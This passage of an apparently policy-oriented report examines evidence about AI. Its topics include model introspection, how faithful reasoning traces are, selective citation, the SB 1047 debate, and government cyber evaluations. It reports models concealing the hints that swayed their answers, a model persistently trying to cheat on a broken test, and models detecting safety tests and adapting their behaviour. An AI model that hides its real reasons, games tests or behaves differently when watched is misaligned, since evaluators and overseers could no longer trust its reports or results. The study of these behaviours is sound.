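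The best reply is that this objection applies a different standard from the one the experiments were meant to test. Lindsey requires a report that is accurate, depends on the internal state, and does not come from the model reading its own output. He also requires an internal representation of the state itself, and acknowledges that his evidence for it is only indirect. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if it meets these conditions. People often make up explanations of their own behaviour too, so unreliability alone can't disqualify a model.

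The dispute is therefore partly about a definition, and further trials cannot settle that part. Officials can usually avoid it by asking which states a model reports, and how reliably. The answer for one state may not apply to another. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an artificially induced "pain" state that changed its behaviour. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, no method of asking produced more reports than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. This finding would contradict the broad claim that models can tell people what is going on inside them, but it is compatible with Lindsey's result about injected words.

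### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. They usually test this by planting a hint in a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model changes its answer to B, a faithful explanation should mention the professor. Early results were poor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Anthropic in which reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

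The result depends on whether one reads a model's reasoning or its final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 87.5% of the models' reasoning contained words that acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a larger gap for GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. That model could accurately be described as either disclosing or concealing what influenced it.

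Results also depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic method rated 69.7% of the outputs faithful and another rated 82.6% faithful. A difference that large between two studies could come entirely from the scoring. A model can also mention a hint without admitting its influence, for example by writing that it noticed the professor's opinion but ignored it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided hints, which newer models follow less often. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Other models then predicted the judgement on a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation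 achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%, so their explanations were informative but left most of the errors in place. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

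A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, which seems to conflict with the null result from Karvonen and colleagues. But Karvonen's outsider had trained on the same evidence about the model as the insider, whereas Mayne's outsiders knew only the case and the answer. An outsider trained on the model's past decisions might close the small gap in Mayne's study. Until someone tests that, the study is better evidence that explanations are useful than that they come from introspection.

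The most direct check is to change the supposed cause. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Gemma 3 27B misread a short program whose two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the program did not produce. The model made the error in 26 of 30 attempts. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", with nothing else changed, it made the error once in 30. This is strong evidence that the names caused most of the errors, and it does not depend on trusting the model's account. A complete investigation of this kind, run by an AI agent, cost one or two dollars.

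### Which claim matters for which decision

A hospital that wants doctors to rely on a model's stated confidence should test the exact product on its own kind of case and compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. Studies of injected thoughts are irrelevant to this decision, and so is calibration on mathematics or general knowledge. The sample need not be huge. Among 200 independent answers given with 95% confidence, a well-calibrated model would usually make between 4 and 16 errors, so 30 errors would be a clear warning. If the model gives nearly the same confidence for every answer, correcting the percentage won't help doctors find the mistakes, and the hospital needs another way to find them.

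An investigator who asks a model why it did something harmful depends on the model explaining itself faithfully. The explanation is a useful lead, but it shouldn't count as a finding until someone has tested it. To do that, the investigator should obtain the model's written reasoning and final answer, the exact model version, the full prompt and the records of any tools it used, then run the model many times with and without the supposed cause. If the company has withdrawn the model, or the incident depended on outside systems that nobody can recreate, the explanation remains a hypothesis, however convincing it sounds.

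Self-prediction matters when a company reports that it asked a model how the model would behave in some situation. Where testers can create the situation safely, they should run the model and observe what it does. Self-reports would be most useful for situations too dangerous to stage, but these usually involve long sequences of actions. The studies that found an advantage for self-prediction found it only for short answers.

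Whether models can detect their own internal states matters to anyone who hopes to find out, by asking a model, if it has been tampered with, has a hidden goal or is suffering. Current evidence does not justify treating a denial as reassurance. A positive report deserves follow-up if the same model rarely gives one in matched controls. Without those controls, it could be another false positive, like Qwen's answer about hands.

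## Spotting selective citation

Selective citation means citing the studies that support a position and leaving out comparable ones that do not. It can mislead an official even when every cited study is sound, current and clear about its terms. Suppose 12 equally good trials have tested whether an AI tool saves time, and four of them found that it does. If a lobbyist accurately describes only those four, a minister who reads nothing else will think the evidence is unanimous. Checking each cited study won't reveal that others were left out.

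Selective citation becomes motivated citation when the wish to support a position drives the choice of studies, but people also cite selectively without noticing. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls that her talks on children's language problems always cited three twin studies with similar results. For a year or two she left out a fourth, which had found something very different, although she knew it well and had worked with its authors. She noticed only when she checked the literature for a review.

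### Selection, miscitation and justification

Every document has to leave something out, and some citation faults don't involve omission. The table shows invented uses of two real trials of AI assistance for software developers. Google's trial measured a speed-up of about 21%, and METR's measured a slowdown of 19%.

| Practice | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest selection | Reviewers decide before searching to cover only trials with at least 50 developers. They include Google's trial and leave out METR's. | Ask what the rule was and when they set it |
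| Selective citation | A vendor cites Google's trial and omits METR's, with no rule that separates them | Search for comparable studies |
| Miscitation | A vendor writes that Google's trial shows AI speeds up all programmers | Read the source |
| Justifying a decision already made | A ministry buys the tool, then looks for a study to put in the press release | Compare the dates, and ask what result would have changed the decision |

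The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is an example of honest selection. Bengio and colleagues state that they narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects the previous edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Citing the report as evidence that bias no longer matters would misrepresent it.

Using research to justify a decision is so common that the sociologist Carol Weiss included it among her seven uses of research in 1979. According to AcaWiki's summary of her article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she thought findings rarely decide a policy directly. More often, ideas from research slowly change how people think about a problem, or researchers are one voice among many in a debate. In what she called the political use, decision-makers have already taken a stand and use research to argue for it. In the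 tactical use, the findings hardly matter. For example, an agency might fund a study to deflect criticism or to gain prestige from a well-known researcher.

Weiss did not condemn the political use of research, because research that already has committed supporters is more likely to affect the outcome, and she wanted all sides to have access to it. A study is no worse because a ministry found it after making up its mind, but the danger is that nobody there had any reason to look for one that supported the other side.

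### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind a single medical claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations between them.

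He compared ten papers that reported original data. Four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the group. The neglected papers contained serious evidence. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients, 28 of whom had no affected muscle fibres. Other researchers ignored the contrary data, and no later paper disputed them.

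Researchers cited the four supportive papers for their conclusion rather than for the reputation of the one laboratory that produced them all. The same laboratory had also written two of the six critical papers, and these went largely uncited, like the other four.

Reviews made the claim look much better supported than it was. Greenberg counted the chains of citations from one paper to the next and found that 95% of those supporting the claim ran through four review papers with no original data. The dozens of citations a reader saw mostly led back to the same few experiments.

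Some citations were also wrong. One study found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two, yet three papers cited the study as confirming the claim. Other papers presented a hypothesis as fact. Of 37 citations for the statement that the protein builds up before other damage appears, nine were to papers that did not discuss the timing.

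Greenberg did not show that the claim is false, and he could not tell which authors had omitted studies on purpose. He also chose the case for its importance to patients, so 94% is not an estimate of how lopsided citation usually is. Citation bias can also favour the less comfortable answer. *Selective citation in scientific literature* covers research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, where studies that found harm to health were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than those that did not.

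The same method would work for AI. A researcher could take one claim, such as "AI makes programmers a fifth faster", collect the policy documents that contain it, and trace every citation back to the original data. Counting which papers governments cite most would be less useful, because a count doesn't show whether the papers support the claims.

### Experiments on politicians and officials

A balanced set of studies helps only if officials read it accurately. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* by surveying all 2,445 Danish city councillors, of whom 954 replied. Some saw parent satisfaction figures for two schools. One school had 107 satisfied and 32 dissatisfied parents, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but a hasty reader might choose the first because it has more satisfied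 parents.

In one experiment, some councillors saw two schools called A and B, while others saw them labelled as a public and a private school. The public and private labels gave councillors with strong views about private provision a reason to prefer one answer. Another experiment did the same with road maintenance. Without those labels, 73–77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views made no significant difference. With the labels, 84–98% answered correctly when the figures fitted their views, but only 38–61% did when the figures contradicted their views most strongly. The labels had a significant effect in three of the four comparisons.

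In a third experiment, councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the influence of prior attitudes. The article's abstract concludes that these attitudes had more influence when there was more evidence, but only one of the four relevant comparisons was statistically significant.

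In that comparison, the private provider had done better. The article's regression implies that going from one row to five raised accuracy from about 77% to 92% among the strongest supporters of private provision, and lowered it from about 50% to 42% among the strongest supporters of public provision. We can safely conclude that more evidence of the same kind didn't help councillors who disliked the answer. Anyone who cites the study as proof that evidence makes politicians more biased overstates the finding. The councillors also knew the figures were fictitious, so they may have taken less care than over a real decision.

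*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) found a similar pattern among 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, who are supposed to be impartial. Staff saw a table of results in which the obvious shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. They interpreted it correctly 65% of the time when it was about a skin cream, but only 45% of the time, worse than guessing, when the same numbers were about the effect of minimum wages on the poor.

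That 20-point gap probably overstates the effect of ideology, because the two stories differed in other ways. For instance, the skin cream story described an experiment, while the minimum wage story described a comparison between regions. The direction of the errors is better evidence of that effect. Staff whose views on inequality were most opposed to the result were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than staff with neutral views. This was true whether the data showed that minimum wages helped or hurt. Views on inequality had no such effect on answers about the skin cream.

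Banuri and colleagues also tried having people work in pairs as a remedy. At a staff retreat, 81 economists from the British department answered alone in the morning, and nearly all of them answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12%, but they were seeing the question for the second time, so practice may explain the gain. Asking people to justify their answers may also help. Christensen and Moynihan found that it reduced bias among members of the public, but politicians were more resistant.

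These experiments show that officials can misread even a small table when they don't like the answer. None of the experiments was about AI or measured which studies people choose to cite.

### The letters and veto on California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Supporters and opponents both said the evidence supported their position.

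Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, opposed California Senate Bill 1047 in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of harm such as mass casualties from advanced models. A source showing that no such harm had happened could support that sentence, but it would not show that future models were safe, and the bill was meant to prevent future harm. Her objection that the bill relied on standardised safety evaluations that did not yet exist avoids this problem. A briefing that quotes her should mention *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which disputes several of her claims. It should also give the date of her letter, because companies testing their own models in 2025 could not rule out that new ones would help novices make biological weapons.

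In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove equally or more dangerous, but he cited no study for this claim about smaller models. A veto message is not a research paper, and the claim may well be true. But the bill's supporters were also arguing from what might happen. If one possibility is a good enough reason to reject a threshold, it is hard to see why another could not justify one. Newsom could reasonably reply that people who propose a law carry the burden of proof, but no study can support or refute that view.

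The supporters relied heavily on authority. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), four well-known academics wrote as senior researchers "deeply concerned" about severe risks from the next generation of AI. In a statement on the California Senate District 11 website after the veto, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence, arguing that some of the world's leading AI minds had crafted it. Expert judgement is a kind of evidence, but readers can't check it the way they can check a test result.

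Critics of the veto have also quoted Newsom's message selectively. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that excessive demands for evidence can delay necessary regulation. It presents Newsom as objecting that nobody had yet observed the risks, and quotes his words about empirical evidence. Although the paper warns readers not to jump to conclusions from quotes out of context, it cuts the start of that sentence, where he grants that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The second half of the paper's quotation begins with the inserted words "we need", although Newsom was describing work already under way.

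### Benchmarks, puzzles and trend lines

Companies, sceptics and safety advocates tend to choose different evidence about what AI can do, but they can overstate that evidence in similar ways.

A company may cite a score from a different model than the one it released. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an essay in favour of AI safety rules, cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of its latest model to a benchmark and released another version to the public. If so, the score was genuine but did not describe the model users got. A company can also choose which scores to publish. If two companies have equally good models, and each model comes out ahead on 10 of 20 benchmarks by chance, each company could publish a table of ten wins and no losses.

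*The Illusion of Thinking* tested a few models from 2025 on four kinds of puzzle, and some of the puzzles were impossible to solve. Sceptics who cite it to show that AI can't reason are relying more on its title than on its tests, and their citation is selective if it leaves out the later retests. An enthusiast who cites only Lawsen's reply is also being selective, because a model still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when other researchers removed the problem of long answers.

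Safety advocates often cite the rapid growth in METR's time horizon. The growth is real, but even a careful summary can omit the success rate behind a figure. Bengio and colleagues list as a key development that agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. This appears to come from METR's 25-minute horizon at 80% success. Few employers would call a programmer reliable if they failed one task in five, and readers of the summary can't tell that "reliably" means 80%. The wording doesn't seem intended to alarm them, since the 50% horizon would have given a much longer time.

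### Conflicts of interest

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with one. Of their first 100 references, 45 have an asterisk. Many of these early references are companies' own descriptions of their models, and there is rarely another source for that information, so the figure is not a sign of bias. It would also be wrong to apply it to the whole list.

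The absence of an asterisk doesn't prove independence either. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper by Google researchers that introduced the design behind most language models, has no asterisk, and neither does OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions. Both meet the definition, so the missing asterisks look like oversights. A university study that a company paid for would get an asterisk only if the company published it.

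Looking for researchers with no ties to industry would not help an official much. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point worked for or received funding from large technology companies. These figures include people whose ties ended years ago. If nearly everyone has a tie, having one doesn't help to tell good studies from bad ones.

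A better question is how much the reader has to take on trust. Industry authorship should hardly affect confidence in a mathematical proof that a computer has checked, or in a public test that outsiders can rerun. For example, critics could find the impossible puzzles in Apple's test without knowing anything about Apple's motives. Confidence should fall much further when a company reports a flattering result from private data and chose which results to release. Access for outsiders helps, as when METR examined Anthropic's internal data, but it helps less if the company then redacts the evidence.

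A result is usually more credible when it embarrasses the company that published it. For example, Anthropic found that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to acknowledge hints. But Hiscott points out that companies may also gain from stressing the dangers of AI, because regulators may then turn to them for guidance.

Ignoring company research altogether would be a mistake, because companies know things about their models that nobody else can find out. But companies also choose what to publish, and policymakers can't find unpublished studies by checking citations. For example, according to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023.

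Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with 17 authors. Five of them, including a Meta vice president and founders of AI companies, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A note added later disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name those affiliations. The article should have disclosed these ties, and they are a good reason to read it more critically. But its main argument is that governments should have strong evidence about the risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. That argument doesn't depend on private data, so readers can judge it for themselves, and its quality doesn't depend on where the authors work.

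Casper and colleagues compare recent statements on AI with older ones on tobacco and climate change. In 1965, a doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. That was bad advice because of what the evidence on smoking showed. Similar advice about AI may be good or bad, depending on the evidence about AI.

Anyone can be accused of having a motive. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell all publicly supported SB 1047, and they now chair or advise the *International AI Safety Report*. Another adviser, Arvind Narayanan, has called it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI. Excluding people with strong views would leave few experts to consult. A motive can explain why someone cited a study, but the soundness of the result depends on the study's methods and data. Readers who suspect a motive have reason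 to check what evidence the person left out.

### A procedure for checking citations

An adviser with a day to check a long document should start with the few claims its recommendations depend on, such as a claim that AI assistants make programmers faster.

Before searching, the adviser should write down a rule for which studies will count, for example all randomised trials with professional developers and tools released in the past year. The rule must not depend on what a study found. The adviser may need to change the rule later, and should then record the reason, because a rule written after seeing the results can exclude any inconvenient study.

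Next, the adviser should trace each citation to the original data and compare its wording with the claim. If the source only cites another source, the adviser should keep tracing, or a review will be counted as new evidence. Quotations need checking too. Casper and colleagues attribute Lofgren's sentence on mass casualties to a letter to Newsom, but it appears in her letter to Wiener. The attribution may still be right, since House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) lists a separate letter to the governor. Anyone who wants to quote the sentence needs to check both letters.

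The adviser should then look for the strongest study that contradicts the document's claim. They can search for the opposite claim ("AI slows down developers") or look through later papers that cite the original study. It is often quicker to ask someone who disagrees with the document which study they would cite. If the best contrary study is weak, the document's claim is more credible.

The adviser should ask whether they would accept the same method if the result were reversed. Someone who dismisses METR's trial because it had only 16 developers should be equally ready to dismiss a trial of the same size that found a speed-up. People are bad at answering this question honestly, so it is better for a colleague to hide the results until the adviser has judged the method. The Danish councillors' views had no significant effect on their accuracy when they didn't know which school was public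 and which was private.

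## New tests by government safety institutes

Checking citations can reveal that a document left out an important study. If nobody has run the study that officials need, a safety institute can do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years. Its US counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

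### What an institute can do that a reader cannot

An institute can test a model before the public can use it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, a few days before its launch.

An institute can also test a model without its safeguards if the developer helps. When a public model refuses to attack a computer network, testers cannot tell from the refusal whether it is able to. Testing it without safeguards can show whether it is, but not what an ordinary user can get from the product.

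An institute can put rival models through the same test. Companies' own scores are seldom comparable, because each company chooses its own prompts, tools and budget. AISI gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the strongest models released four months before it.

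Testing every model the same way can still be unfair if the method suits some models better than others. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their ability to attack a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. Adding a cheap piece of software to that model upset the ranking. An institute should use the same set-up for every model if it wants to know which is better under equal conditions, but should look for the best set-up for each one if it wants to know how dangerous they could become.

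### From a threat to a published result

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, divides benchmark testing into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as voluntary and preliminary. AISI's cybersecurity tests follow the same stages, with some extra steps because the models act as agents.

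Designing a new test starts with a threat and a testable claim about it. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity risk is more testable than "this model is good at hacking," which is too vague. A model can meet the definition in two ways, one of which is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The task also has to match the claim being tested. Short exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack needs many steps in a row. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises but completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had planted a weakness in that simulation for models to find. A model that finds a planted weakness may still be unable to break into a network whose designers tried to leave none. AISI's *Cyber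 Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore used a new simulated network, Zero Energy, which had no planted route and whose design experts had reviewed for security.

A human baseline shows how hard a task is. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take people 20 hours. This estimate is useful for scale, but weaker evidence than timing skilled people on the task, as METR does for its time horizons. Some news coverage contrasted the five months it took to build Zero Energy with the five hours of the fastest AI run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it.

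Testers also have to decide how much computing each attempt may use and publish that limit with the result. For example, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can do with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports both the estimate and its limit of 2.5 million tokens. A higher limit would change the task lengths and perhaps the trend.

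Repeated runs show how much a result depends on luck. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which proves that it could do the task but is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Counting completed steps gives more information from the same runs. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, which an all-or-nothing score would not show. Averages can also hide inconsistency, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points NIST to research on agent reliability for this part of the guidance.

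Someone then has to read the transcripts, because a model can pass by cheating or fail because the test is broken. AISI built an automated check for cheating and tried it on cases people had already identified by hand, to estimate how many it misses. AISI treats the check's counts as minimums. In one case, a configuration error had made the test impossible to solve, like Apple's river crossings with too small a boat. The model persistently tried to cheat, but a table of scores would have shown only that it failed.

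### What the margin of error covers

NIST's second document, AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, argue that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their figures. The paper's most useful idea for officials is the distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the test makers might have chosen.

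Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is then 90%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 94%, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating the same questions cannot narrow this interval because the model never changes its answers, so the tester needs more questions. If the answers varied between attempts, repeating each question would help somewhat.

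As a result, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark even when it is unclear which would do better on similar questions. NIST's *New Report* describes such pairs among the 22 models its researchers compared on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. It also describes hierarchical statistical models that can narrow the intervals but require extra assumptions.

Two tasks with the same average score can still differ in ways that matter to a user. Models scored about 83% on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their success varied more between questions. A user could therefore learn which table problems to avoid, while on the logic problems it might work better to ask several times and compare the answers.

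The same analysis found that the difficulty ratings from GPQA's question writers had little to do with how hard the questions were for models. Headlines such as "AI passes the hardest level" may therefore mislead readers.

### The Zero Energy result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run was lost to an unrelated technical fault. Given only the objective, the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

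Given 12 successes in 12 attempts, the model's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, though it may be below 100%. A model with a true rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

Headlines quote the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run of the same model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. These are still low prices for an attack on a hardened network, so quoting the best run exaggerates the result but doesn't change the conclusion much.

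The conditions matter more. The table lists the main ones, with the direction in which each probably moved the result.

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Shows what the models can do, not what public users can get them to do |
| Configuration error that put internal systems within reach from the start | Made the task easier |
| Automated protection, but nobody watching for attacks or responding | Made it easier |
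| One Windows security feature off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Made it easier |
| No internet access | Made it harder |
| No human help, and a limited budget | Made it harder |
| Small network without cloud services or real users | Could go either way |

The setup error is the most serious of these. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. The runs are strong evidence that the models can move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The error does not undermine the comparison between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, as it apparently did, and still failed.

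AISI concludes that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both newer models. That seems right for the part of the definition about new attacks from a high-level goal, although the first stage of the attack was largely missing. The result is little evidence of whether the models could escape a team of defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, partly because models may soon succeed at all the tests that lack them.

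AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even with the same set-up, a model that fails all 12 of its runs could have a true success rate as high as 22%.

### CAISI's scores and the developers' own

Two credible sources disagreed about how capable DeepSeek V4 Pro is, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). DeepSeek's own results put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

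| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
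| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% |

The two sides' results differ mostly because they chose different tests, and may both be accurate. CAISI ran the model with the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. In CAISI's results, the model does not lag behind Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics. The large gaps are on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which are in DeepSeek's report.

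Two of the three tests with large gaps were not public, so DeepSeek's model may have memorised the public tests. But those tests also measure different skills, and the model may instead be worse at long programming tasks and abstract puzzles than at examination questions. Testing the model on a mathematics contest held after its release would help to separate the two explanations.

CAISI also combined nine scores into one figure. It used a method from educational testing that estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, based on which tasks each model solves. The chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ−δ)), so a model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus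 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time.

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek lags by eight months depends on counting five fields equally, although the gap is large in some and absent in others. A university choosing a model for mathematics could ignore the lag, while an official worried about cyberattacks would find that the average understates it. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't keep only those unfavourable to DeepSeek, but this doesn't show that it chose the right five fields.

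An earlier CAISI evaluation, from late 2025, had a similar pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 93% on a mathematics contest, and GPT-5 scored 92%. But on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. This makes it less likely that the DeepSeek result is a quirk of one model, although CAISI ran both evaluations and may have made the same assumptions in each.

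### Different testers, same model

Two laboratories can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets. Comparing CAISI's score for one model with a rival developer's score for its own model would therefore favour the rival's model. Comparing scores within CAISI's own table avoids this problem.

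Results can differ even more when testers use different tasks. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on tasks involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14% and 17% at all three levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite".

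Both testers found a large improvement, which makes that conclusion more secure than either result alone would. The graded scores also show that GPT-5.6 Sol had some of these skills and that GPT-6 Astra had limits, both of which someone who saw only Zero Energy might miss. But they show the same problem with difficulty ratings as before, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

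Institutes can reduce such differences by testing together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Moonshot model that was due to be released for download within days. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 succeeded at none of 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20. Because of how the institutes had to run the model, they could give it only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of its ability had a wide margin of error.

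The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison, which is the right way to compare what the models can do. Judging what help a criminal could get today requires a different comparison, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

Shared rules for running tests would also help. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, has published best practices for automated evaluations. They don't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow them exactly and still disagree about what their scores mean. They also exclude attempts to break a model's safeguards and the special problems of testing agents.

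### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. OpenAI says its newer models can often do this (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

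A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not do so in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 scenarios. If it recognised none of them as tests, its true rate of bad behaviour is probably below 3%. If it recognised 90, only the other ten are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and ten clean results are compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

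That calculation is pessimistic because it ignores the other 90 scenarios. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Researchers can examine this by comparing how a model behaves when it mentions a test with how it behaves when it does not, though a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Until such comparisons exist for a given model, an official should treat a clean result as evidence of how the model behaves when it is observed.

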